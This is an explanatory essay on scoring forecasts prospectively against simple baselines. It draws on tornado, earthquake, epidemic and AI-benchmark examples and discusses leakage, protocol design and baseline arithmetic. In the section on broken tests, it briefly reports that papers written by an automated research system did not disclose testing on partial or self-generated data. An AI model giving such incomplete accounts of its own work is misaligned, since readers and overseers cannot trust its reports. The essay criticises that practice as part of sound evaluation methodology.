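# Prospective testing of AI and hazard forecasts against simple baselines

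## What a prospective test against a simple baseline is

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, often with a probability attached. In a prospective test, the tester fixes the forecast, the scoring rule, and a simple competing forecast called the baseline before the outcome occurs. The baseline may be as plain as "tomorrow will be like today" or "this happens about once in fifty years". A forecast has skill if it scores better than the baseline. Meteorologists worked out many of these ideas in the 1880s and 1890s, and seismologists organised large experiments around them in the 2000s. Researchers now apply them to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and to AI systems that forecast.

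### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Usually twice a day, Finley stated for each district whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, in most cases over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the three months of results into one table:

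| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the share of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Although the difference is only 1.6 percentage points, Finley made 95 errors, nearly twice the 51 that always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced.

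Finley did know something about tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, although tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of all occasions. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random, about two would have come true. Many warnings were false alarms, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, puts the number of warnings at roughly twice the number of tornadoes. But someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have given no warning of any of the 51 tornadoes.

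Gilbert's main objection was that counting correct forecasts treats "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard to get right, when "no tornado" is nearly always true. He therefore proposed a measure that first subtracts the hits expected from chance. A perfect forecaster scores 1 on this measure, Finley scores 0.216, and always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0. So Finley's forecasts lose to the baseline when scored by the number correct but beat it on Gilbert's measure. Within six months of Finley's paper, the philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed a measure that gives Finley 0.523, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle one that gives him 0.142. Each measure captures something real about the forecasts, but someone who can choose among them after seeing the results can make Finley look good or bad. This is the main reason to settle the scoring rule before the test.

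### Forecast, outcome, baseline, skill

Seismologists distinguish forecasts from predictions. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a prediction as naming the place, time and magnitude of a coming earthquake precisely enough to plan an evacuation, which nobody can currently do. A forecast gives a probability for a region, a period and a range of magnitudes. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 30% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more near Los Angeles within ten years. According to the same paper, a testable forecast must state its place, time and magnitude limits, use only data available beforehand, and allow anyone to tell without further interpretation whether it came true.

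Forecasts are scored against the agreed observations, which may differ from what happened. Finley counted a tornado only if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during the forecast period, and he admitted that the 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the area. Some of the 72 forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

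Gilbert was already using the word "skill" in 1884. Murphy gives its modern meaning as accuracy relative to a standard of reference, commonly chance, climatology (the long-run frequency for that place and season) or persistence (the latest observed value, carried forward). Skill therefore has no meaning until the reference is specified. Zhang and colleagues describe an earthquake model, built only from satellite measurements of artificial light at night, that earned positive scores against a reference that assumed earthquakes are equally likely everywhere. Bright, settled places tend to have fewer earthquakes, so the model beat that reference without containing any information about what causes earthquakes.

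### Three ways to test

Eos' *Operational earthquake forecasting* defines prospective testing as "testing against future data that didn't exist when a forecast was made". The template for such experiments came from California, where scientists in a working group called RELM (Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models) used data from before 2006 to forecast how many earthquakes would fall in each of many small bins of space, time and magnitude between 2006 and 2011. Nobody can tailor a model to earthquakes that haven't happened yet, and *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) credits this design with effectively removing the worry about overfitting, the tailoring of a model to chance patterns in past data. RELM grew into the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which by 2018 was testing over four hundred models and model versions, according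 to Michael and Werner (2018) in *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory*.

A prospective test requires waiting for events to occur. CSEP's Italian experiment began in 2009, and Michael and Werner report that it had collected only 14 earthquakes above its magnitude threshold. Strictly, a prospective result also holds only for the period of the test.

A test is prospective only if the testing method and the baseline, as well as the forecast, are set in advance. In 1988 a working group issued 30-year probabilities for large earthquakes on 16 fault segments in California. When the period was nearly over, the seismologist D. D. Jackson scored them. One earthquake, at Parkfield in 2004, clearly matched the forecast. Another, Loma Prieta in 1989, may or may not have occurred on the fault in question, and the forecast passed a test of the total number of earthquakes only if Loma Prieta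 counted. A simpler model with constant probabilities did better than the official one. Jackson conceded, however, that this was not truly a prospective test, because nobody had agreed on the testing method in 1988. The test of Finley's forecasts was not fully prospective either, because his critics introduced the baseline after he had issued them. This does not weaken Gilbert's argument, because "never a tornado" leaves so little room for tailoring, but it would if the baseline were more adjustable.

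When waiting for new events is impractical, researchers run a pseudo-prospective test, in which they hold back part of the past and treat it as the future. Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, tested two versions of ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), a statistical model in which every earthquake raises the rate of further ones. The benchmark version had a single background rate for the whole region, while the more elaborate version let the rate vary from place to place. For each of the 288 months from January 2000 to December 2023, they fitted both versions to the earthquakes recorded up to then, simulated the month 100,000 times with each, and compared how much probability each had given to the numbers of earthquakes that occurred. The elaborate version forecast better when earthquakes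 were plentiful, as with low magnitude thresholds, but when they were scarce, random variation obscured the difference between the two.

A pseudo-prospective test yields hundreds of forecast periods at once and shows whether a method would have worked if someone had run it mechanically. But the people who chose the models, the region and the magnitude thresholds already knew what had happened, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such knowledge can influence a model even indirectly. They also point out that researchers usually run these tests on cleaned-up records. A live earthquake catalogue misses some events and misplaces others, and it may omit a magnitude 7 shock that comes shortly after a magnitude 8. A model that does well on the corrected catalogue may do worse on the one available when the forecast is made. Li and colleagues regard pseudo-prospective work as a preparation for, or a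 complement to, prospective testing.

A retrospective test is weaker still, because it compares a model with outcomes that its makers already knew and may have used to build it. Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) checked eighteen five-year forecasts against past Italian earthquakes while the prospective experiment was getting under way. It cautions that a good result might show only that a model fits the data used to calibrate it. One aim was to weed out models that consistently failed even on past data, since they were unlikely to forecast future earthquakes well.

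### Why an elaborate model can lose

A model that contains more knowledge can forecast worse than a rule with almost none. The most common reason is that the model has fitted noise, because the modeller sets its parameters using past data, which contain accidents as well as patterns. Suppose a modeller fits a regression model with *p* parameters to *n* observations, each with random noise of variance σ². Even if the model has exactly the right form, its average squared error will be about σ²(1 − *p*/*n*) on those observations and about σ²(1 + *p*/*n*) on new outcomes under the same conditions. With 10 parameters and 20 observations, the average squared error is about half the noise variance on the fitted data and one and a half times the noise variance on new outcomes.

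The simplest alternative is the average of the past observations. It has one parameter, and its error on new outcomes is σ²(1 + 1/*n*) plus a penalty *B* for ignoring any real pattern. The average therefore forecasts better than the correct model with *p* parameters whenever *B* is smaller than σ²(*p* − 1)/*n*. A rule can be quite wrong about how the world works and still forecast better than a correct model if the data are few and noisy enough, but this advantage disappears when data are abundant.

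Extra parameters sometimes neither harm nor improve a forecast. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues presented a neural network with 13,451 parameters that forecast where aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a measure of the chance that a model ranks a random place with aftershocks above a random place without them; guessing gives 0.5. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, also got 0.85 with a two-parameter formula. A variant based on the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the fault reached 0.86. These results all concern past earthquakes, so they are weak evidence about which model would forecast future aftershocks better, but they show no advantage for the network.

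The world may also change after the modeller has finished. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, found that several forecasts that had passed a test of the number of earthquakes in 2006–2010 overestimated the number in 2011–2015. A fitted relationship stays wrong until someone refits it, and a long-run average also goes out of date. A "no change" rule adjusts sooner because it starts again from each new observation.

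Leakage occurs when information about the outcomes reaches the model before it makes the forecast. It inflates the earlier results without making the model itself worse, so a lead over the baseline vanishes once the outcomes are truly unknown. The risk is acute for models trained on huge collections of data. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, cites a survey of 401 datasets used across 22 such forecasting models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models.

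In some cases the lead was never large. Hyndman complains that papers on these models routinely compare them with badly tuned versions of the classical methods. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 earthquake papers that used AI and found that only 66.9% compared the model with any baseline, most often another machine-learning method or the assumption that earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate. A model that has beaten only baselines like these may well lose to a good simple one.

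### Where such tests matter, and how they proceed

Hazard forecasts, which cover earthquakes, storms, epidemics and armed conflict, are the oldest use of these tests. People also forecast what AI systems will be able to do and by when, and AI systems now make their own forecasts about the weather and world events. Testers face much the same difficulties with all three kinds of forecast.

One problem is that independent outcomes are scarce. A great earthquake can set off thousands of aftershocks, but they all result from a single event, so counting them as separate trials overstates the evidence. Likewise, one new AI model can break records on many tests in the same week, and one election can settle dozens of forecasting questions.

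When the stakes are high, a forecast can be useful even at a low probability. Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, argued in 1890 that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast. The more loss a correct warning prevents compared with the loss a false one causes, the lower the probability needed to justify it. Skill and usefulness are therefore different, and a test against a baseline directly measures only skill.

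Forecasts tend to get public attention before they are compared with a simple baseline. *Nature* ran a news story in August 2018 headlined "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". Mignan and Broccardo's reply, which used a two-parameter model as the baseline, is dated April 2019.

The remedy is largely to do things in the right order. The tester first writes down the test, including what will count as an outcome and who will decide doubtful cases. The tester then chooses a baseline, which should be the strongest simple rule available and not the most convenient one. When the outcomes arrive, the tester scores the forecast and the baseline in the same way on the same cases, then checks whether the difference is larger than luck would produce with so few events. The tester reports a result only after these steps. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen, who reviewed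 Finley's figures in 1893, thought that the public should get a statement "as direct and as free from excuses as possible", with concrete examples.

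## Writing down the test before the outcomes are known

A good test protocol lets a stranger score the forecasts without asking any questions. Much of it deals with problems such as a revised measurement, a crashed computer or a question that turns out to have no answer. CSEP's California experiment, which produced new earthquake forecasts every day from August 2007 to August 2018, is an unusually well-documented example. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) published the archive in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. It holds over 50,000 forecasts from 25 models by nine research groups.

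### What the protocol has to settle

The target event needs a threshold, a region and a period. In the California test, the target was any earthquake of magnitude 3.95 or more, at most 30 km deep, within a fixed region and a single day, from midnight to midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The organisers divided the region into 7,682 squares and the magnitudes into 51 classes, so each forecast gave an expected number of earthquakes for each of 391,782 combinations of place and magnitude. The threshold largely determines how much evidence a test yields. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) scored these forecasts and counted 131 target earthquakes between January 2013 and July 2016. With the threshold at 4.95, they had only 7, according to their supplementary material.

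The protocol must also name one authoritative record of the outcomes and a date for copying it, because records change. Seismologists revise magnitudes after an event, and a revision of a tenth of a unit can determine whether an earthquake is included in the test. In disease data, even the categories can change. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which teams estimate which coronavirus variants are circulating. The list of variants changes from week to week, and the models that assign virus samples to variants change too, so the same sample may later count as a different outcome. The tester therefore needs a copy of the data taken at the deadline, containing everything the forecaster may use, and another taken on a fixed later date for scoring.

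The forecast format must suit the score, since a probability score can't be computed from a map of red and yellow zones. The submission deadline has to fall before the forecast period opens, and someone other than the forecaster should record when each forecast arrives.

Forecasts will sometimes be missing. Bayona and colleagues compared two models only on days when both had issued a forecast. That is fair if failures are random, but it leaves out the days when a model crashed, and these may well be the busy days after a large earthquake. The alternative is to fill each gap with the baseline's forecast, so that the model gains nothing over the baseline that day. This measures how useful the model would have been to someone who relied on it. Reporting both results takes little extra work.

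The protocol should specify the baseline as exactly as it specifies the model. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a statistics blog post, points out that machine-learning researchers have an incentive to keep tuning their own model and leave the baseline weak. If the protocol names the baseline's code and settings, along with the score and the statistical test, nobody can weaken the baseline later.

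Some questions never get a clear answer. The protocol should name a referee, set a date for the decision, and state whether an unresolvable question is excluded or counted as "no". Counting it as "no" favours the forecast with the lower probability, so excluding it is usually safer, provided the tester reports how many questions were excluded.

### Two specimens

The table shows these items filled in for two invented tests. The earthquake test closely follows CSEP's design. In the AI test, a team forecasts the best score on an imaginary benchmark of 500 programming tasks, which its operator keeps private.

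| Item | Earthquakes in California | Best score on an AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | Earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, at most 30 km deep | Highest score of any AI model that the public can use or download |
| Region or scope | The 7,682 squares of the CSEP region | Version 1.0 of the tasks, with the operator's own test software |
| Period | Every UTC day from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 | The last day of each month in 2027 |
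| Outcome data | The US ComCat catalogue, as downloaded 90 days after the forecast day | The operator's results table at 12:00 UTC that day; each score is the mean of five runs |
| Forecast format | Expected number of earthquakes in each of 391,782 bins | The scores that the outcome has a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95% chance of staying below |
| Deadline | 00:00 UTC on the forecast day | 23:59 UTC on the first day of the month |
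| Model version | One software package with fixed parameters; any change enters as a new model | The team may change its method, but publishes each version with its forecast |
| Missing forecast | The baseline's forecast takes its place; a second result covers only days with both | The baseline's forecast takes its place |
| Baseline | A map of long-run earthquake rates that stay the same every day | Last month's best score plus the spread of monthly changes seen in 2026 |
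| Score | Log score of the model minus that of the baseline, per earthquake | Quantile loss, a proper scoring rule for this format, averaged over the year |
| Statistical test | 95% interval from resampling whole 30-day blocks | None; the tester publishes all twelve monthly differences |
| Unresolvable cases | The downloaded catalogue decides; if ComCat closes, the test ends on its last complete day | The operator removes faulty tasks from every model's score; if more than 25 are faulty, the remaining months are void |

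The 30-day blocks keep most aftershocks in the same block as the earthquake that triggered them. The AI test has no significance test because twelve months of a mostly rising record are too few, and too closely correlated, to support one. It is better to state this before the outcomes are known than to choose a test afterward because it gives the desired result.

### Frozen and updated models

The earthquake example uses a frozen model, while the AI forecasters may change their method as they go. A frozen model still takes in new data. In California the forecasts changed every midnight as new earthquakes entered the catalogue, but most models kept the same parameters throughout. This ties the result to one identifiable model, so its makers can learn something specific from a failure. The drawback is that the parameters can become outdated. One version of ETAS, the aftershock model, began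 forecasting in 2007 with parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984. Bayona and colleagues recommend more regular updates to the parameters that govern how many aftershocks an earthquake produces.

If modellers refit a model on a schedule they set in advance, as Li and colleagues did every month in their experiment on Chinese earthquakes, the test evaluates the model together with its refitting schedule and data. If they may change anything they like during the test, it evaluates the modellers together with their tools. Agencies that issue public forecasts work much like the second case, so its result may be the most relevant one for their users. But nobody can tell afterwards which version was responsible for a good record, and it may have come from a method that the team has since dropped.

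To let modellers improve their models without changing past results, CSEP entered each revised model as a new competitor with its own start date and kept the old one running. Two versions of ETAS that differed only in how finely they smoothed the map of past earthquakes ran side by side, and the finer one forecast significantly better between 2013 and 2016. Because models start at different times under this system, a fair comparison can cover only the period they share.

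Freezing a commercial AI model takes more care because a company can change the model without changing the product name. A frozen test therefore needs a dated snapshot or a downloaded copy of the model, along with the prompts, the tools and the settings that control randomness. Testing by product name is also legitimate, but it measures the service customers received rather than a fixed model.

### Time stamps, archives and containers

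Readers need evidence that a forecast existed before its outcome. The simplest method is to deposit the forecast in a public archive that records when it arrived. Dates inside a file and commit dates in git, a version-control system, are weak evidence because the author can change them. A forecaster who wants to keep the forecast secret at first can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Once the file is released, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches, since any change to the file would produce a different one.

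Epidemic forecasters have built shared repositories called hubs. Reich, Cornell and colleagues (2020), in *The Zoltar forecast archive*, proposed a common format for probabilistic forecasts and built an archive that uses it. Hubverse, an open-source project, now supplies a common format for whole hubs. The organisers write the forecasting task into a configuration file, which specifies whether teams submit means, quantiles, full distributions or simulated samples, and software checks each submission against it. According to the documentation page *Structure of hub repositories*, observed outcomes go in their own folder, with instructions for calculating the targets from them. One scoring program can then process every team's files.

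CSEP went further by keeping modellers out of the daily runs. Research groups handed over their code, and staff at a testing centre in California tried it out on one machine, checked its stability for weeks or months on a second, and ran it on a third. System failures still destroyed some forecasts permanently, especially from 2016 on, according to the supplementary material. CSEP also had to retire the original version of STEP, a model of short-term earthquake probabilities, because of software licensing. That version ran in the commercial program MATLAB. Its Java replacement covered only part of the test region, so the two records can't simply be combined.

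Containers solve part of this problem by packaging a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on another computer years later. But a container doesn't help when a software licence expires, and it can be used to regenerate a lost forecast only if someone has kept the input data as they were on the day the forecast was made. The safest course is to use free software and archive the forecasts in more than one place.

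Keeping the forecasts also makes it possible to find errors that don't show in a model's published description. One model's files implied about 1.6 × 10⁻³ earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more per square kilometre per day, but its makers had published a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, over 4,500 times lower. Bayona and colleagues called for a review of the code. Serafini and colleagues found five dates on which a model had two different forecasts on file. They compared each with the forecasts for neighbouring days and, if neither looked clearly better, kept the more recent one. Five cases in 50,000 make little difference, but with a written rule, such as "the last file before the deadline counts", they would not have had to choose.

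Two open programs now do much of the testing centre's work. pyCSEP loads forecasts and earthquake catalogues and computes the standard tests. floatCSEP runs a whole experiment from one readable configuration file (Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues, 2026, *floatCSEP*). It fetches the catalogue, runs each model in a container, scores the forecasts and writes a report. Its "reproduce" command repeats a finished experiment and compares the new results with the old. *Reproducible earthquake forecasting experiments with pyCSEP* recreates results from the RELM experiment with such tools, but cautions that experiments on users' own machines supplement testing centres rather than replace them. A successful rerun proves that the results follow from the files, but only the time stamp proves that the files existed before the earthquakes.

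### Leakage

Anyone can now score a new model against the California archive, but the test is only pseudo-prospective because the outcomes are already known. Serafini and colleagues advise developers to train only on earthquakes from before 2008 and to update each forecast using only earthquakes that preceded it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, is the standard account of how leakage affects such exercises. It collects 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. In some papers, the researchers had let test data into the training, for instance by using the whole dataset to choose the model's inputs. In others, an input revealed the answer, as when a model "predicted" high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs. Others tested on the wrong cases, including events older than the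 training data.

Kapoor and Narayanan then re-analysed research on predicting civil war. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 made predictions on separate test data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex machine-learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 in the other, as measured by AUC, the ranking measure on which the aftershock models scored about 0.85. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the project's website, notes that no reader could have caught the errors from the papers alone. By May 2024, its running list included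 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) later measured the effects of different kinds of leak in 600 paired comparisons with and without a leak. Leaks that exposed the outcomes of test cases, or put copies of those cases into the training data, raised AUC by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average. Rescaling the data or filling gaps with the column's median before setting aside the test set made almost no difference. This result is compatible with the civil-war finding, where filled-in values caused much of the problem. A median carries very little information about any one case, but more elaborate methods fill a gap from the other columns, which may include the outcome.

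Medical studies show larger effects. Among studies that detect schizophrenia from brain waves, the median best accuracy was 97% in those with leakage and 86% in those without, according to *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*. The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites a cleaner comparison on a single set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when slices from the same person's scan could appear in both training and test data, and 66% when they could not.

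For forecasting, the order of events matters most. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that, across 14 datasets with genuine dates, randomly mixing past and future data inflated AUC by about 0.023 on average. Web search can also leak later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that Google's date filter let through major later information on 71% of forecasting questions. A prospective test prevents both kinds of leakage and leaves only the risk that someone submits a forecast late or revises an input afterward.

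### What a broken test looks like

If testers re-run a test without disclosing it, they can report one good score and leave no record of the others. Suppose an AI model has a 60% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, independently. Its score then varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only that run inflates the score by about 3.4 points. Real models vary less, since they nearly always solve some tasks and nearly never solve others. Roth measured the effect on ordinary datasets and found that keeping the best of ten random starting points raised AUC by 0.045 on average, although the gain vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. Testers can guard against this by publishing a log of every run, including the failures. The log matters more when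 the testing is automated. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined papers written by Agent Laboratory, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, and found that they did not disclose when the system had tested on only part of the data or on data it had generated itself.

Recording the metric in advance makes it easy to spot a later change, which is almost impossible otherwise. In Roth's study, the choice of metric reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. The choice of statistical test can matter as much. When Bayona and colleagues compared the total number of earthquakes with the forecasts of 21 models, only two models passed a test that treats earthquakes as independent events, while 20 passed a test that allows for clustering. Earthquakes do cluster, so the second test is more sensible, and they reported both results. Either result alone would have given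 readers a very different impression of the models.

If difficult days are left out, there will be fewer scored forecasts than days in the period. The reason given for leaving them out may sound innocent. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) describes an earlier machine-learning benchmark for Japan that omitted November 2010 to December 2011 on the grounds that the earthquake sequences were "too long" and "outliers". Those sequences included the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of March 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan, and its aftershocks. A model could do well on that benchmark without being tested on the kind of event people most want forecast.

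Ambiguous resolution criteria usually go unnoticed until people disagree about a particular case, such as whether the Loma Prieta earthquake counted under California's 1988 earthquake probabilities. In AI forecasting, the subject of a question may also cease to exist. For example, OpenAI dropped a risk category, which voided a survey question about it. A referee should rule on such cases without seeing the forecasts, because it is hard to ignore which answer helps which side.

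## Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline in a protocol can decide the result of the test. *Mind the Baseline* scored influenza forecasts from a shared hub against ten simple baselines. The share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on which baseline was used, and some choices also changed the ranking of the models substantially. None of the ten met every criterion for a good baseline. Even a well-calibrated baseline can forecast poorly, because it can give the same vague forecast every week.

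### The usual baselines and when they fit

The base rate is the share of past occasions on which an event happened. Like climatology, it suits events that depend little on what happened recently, and dates so far ahead that today's conditions no longer matter. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses climatology in its AI Weather Quest, a competition for forecasts three to five weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the organisers use five dates around the target date from each of 20 years, which gives 100 observations. They divide these into five equally likely ranges, so the baseline always gives each range a 20% chance.

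The raw base rate of a rare event can be zero, which would imply that the event is impossible. A common remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary occasion with the event and one without it. If something has not happened in 50 years, the rule gives it a chance of 1/52, or 1.9%, for next year.

Persistence suits quantities that change slowly compared with the time to the target date. Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022) warn in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* that it quickly fails when a series is very noisy, periodic or trending. The US influenza and COVID-19 hubs use a probabilistic version, described in *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a paper on West Nile virus. This forecast is centred on the latest weekly count. For the spread, the forecaster takes all past week-to-week changes, counts each one again with the opposite sign, and cuts the forecast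 off at zero.

When a series has a strong cycle, seasonal persistence is a better baseline than plain persistence. It repeats the value from the same week last year, or the same hour yesterday. Solar power forecasters often instead divide the measured sunlight by the amount expected under a clear sky at that hour. They can then apply persistence to the ratio, which no longer rises and falls with the sun.

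Trend extrapolation makes sense for steady growth, such as the early weeks of an epidemic. One baseline in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* multiplied the latest observation by its ratio to the previous one, so a rise from 1,000 cases to 1,200 would give a forecast of 1,440. But extrapolation amplifies noise. If successive values are independent, with variance *s*², extending a straight line through the last two gives an expected squared error of 6*s*², compared with *s*² for the long-run average. Choosing which curve to extrapolate is especially hard for AI benchmark scores, which may climb quickly and then level off near 100%.

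When one event makes another more likely, the natural baseline is a clustering rule, which forecasts another event soon after each one. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, give the example of forecasting rain tomorrow if it rains today, and no rain otherwise. They argue that a meteorologist's predictions have little value if they do no better than this rule.

If a market price or an expert consensus exists at the deadline, it belongs among the baselines because anyone could have copied it. Market prices now exist for some hazards. For example, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) evaluated forecasts of US influenza hospitalisations from the prediction market Polymarket. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* similarly advises researchers to compare their forecasts, where possible, with any published model that has already done significantly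 better than simpler models on the same kind of target.

The most demanding baseline that evaluators can build themselves is a small, well-tuned statistical model. Knaff and Landsea (1997) built one for El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*. Their regression combines climatology, persistence and the recent month-to-month trend. They avoided predictors that would imply any physical understanding because they wanted the best possible "no-skill" forecast for elaborate models to beat.

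### The arithmetic of persistence and climatology

A short calculation shows when the latest value is a better forecast than the long-run average. Suppose a quantity has mean *m* and variance *s*², and its latest value *x* has correlation *r* with its value *y* on the target date. Suppose also that the series is stationary, meaning that *m*, *s*² and *r* stay the same over time.

Climatology forecasts the mean, *m*, so its expected squared error is the variance, *s*². Persistence forecasts the latest value, *x*, so its expected squared error is the variance of *y* − *x*, which is *s*² + *s*² − 2*rs*², or 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Damped persistence moves only a fraction *r* of the way from the mean to the latest value, forecasting *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). Its expected squared error is *s*² + *r*²*s*² − 2*r*²*s*², or *s*²(1 − *r*²).

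| Baseline | Expected squared error | With *r* = 0.8 | With *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | *s*² | 1.00*s*² | 1.00*s*² |
| Persistence | 2*s*²(1 − *r*) | 0.40*s*² | 1.40*s*² |
| Damped persistence | *s*²(1 − *r*²) | 0.36*s*² | 0.91*s*² |

Persistence beats climatology only when *r* exceeds 0.5, because 2(1 − *r*) must be less than 1. As the target date moves further away, *r* usually falls towards zero and the squared error of persistence rises towards 2*s*². Its typical error is then √2 times that of climatology. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) notes that persistence errors stop growing at this level.

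For wind forecasts, the better baseline can change within two days. In *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021), a calibrated form of persistence had an average error about 7% lower than climatology's over the first 24 hours. Over the next 24 hours, climatology's error was about 3% lower.

If *m* and *r* are known, damped persistence is never worse than climatology or persistence. Its error is *r*²*s*² lower than climatology's and (1 − *r*)²*s*² lower than persistence's. Its advantage over the better of the two is greatest at *r* = 0.5, where both have an error of *s*² and damped persistence has 0.75*s*². In practice the forecaster must estimate *m* and *r* from past data, and estimates from a short record may be poor enough to lose this advantage.

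A model looks less skilful when it is compared with a more accurate baseline. If *r* is 0.8 and a model has a squared error of 0.30*s*², its error is 70% lower than climatology's, 25% lower than persistence's and only 17% lower than damped persistence's. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted the combined baseline. He was surprised that the underlying results had affected practice so little after more than 30 years in the literature.

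### A ladder of baselines

Testers can compare a forecast with several baselines with little extra work. The comparisons below are ordered from least to most informative.

| Rung | Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An equal chance for every place or outcome | The forecast contains some information, perhaps only about where events usually happen |
| 2 | Base rate or climatology | It adds something to the long-run record for that place and season |
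| 3 | Persistence, seasonal persistence or a trend, whichever suits the series | It anticipates changes that simple continuation misses |
| 4 | Damped persistence or a clustering rule | It adds something to the ordinary after-effects of recent events |
| 5 | A small, well-tuned statistical model | The extra data or complexity improves the forecast |
| 6 | The best price, consensus or published forecast available at the deadline | It improves on what people could already have used |

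A higher-ranked baseline is not always harder to beat. When *r* = 0.3, for instance, persistence is easier to beat than climatology. Palma, Peraza and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference and Transformers* by recognising added value only where an AI model beat both climatology and SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal forecasting system. Where SEAS5 does badly, a model could beat it merely by forecasting close to the long-run average.

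The protocol should still name one baseline as the main comparison. Voyant and colleagues suggest using the most accurate method that works whatever type of data is available and requires no specialist knowledge. The tester should judge accuracy on data from before the test. Picking the best of six baselines after the outcomes are known would be unfair to the model, because that baseline's score is probably due in part to luck.

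### Baselines that are too weak

The clearest example of a baseline that is too easy to beat comes from earthquake prediction. Researchers have often tested predictions against a Poisson model, in which one earthquake doesn't change the chance of another. Others shuffle the dates of real earthquakes, which also removes most of the clustering in time, and count how many predictions would have succeeded by chance in this artificial record. If many more succeeded in the real record, they conclude that the method works.

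Luen and Stark tested an intentionally crude rule this way. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more worldwide, the rule raises an alarm for another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. The global catalogue for 2000–2004 contained 2,013 qualifying earthquakes, so the rule raised 2,013 alarms. To avoid crediting the rule for ordinary aftershocks, they counted a success only if no larger earthquake had occurred within 50 kilometres in the previous 21 days.

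The rule predicted 85 earthquakes with alarms that covered less than 0.04% of the space and time in the study. Luen and Stark then shuffled the earthquakes' dates 1,000 times, leaving the places, magnitudes and alarms unchanged, and the rule predicted at most 48 earthquakes in any shuffle. The estimated probability of predicting at least 85 by chance was below 0.001.

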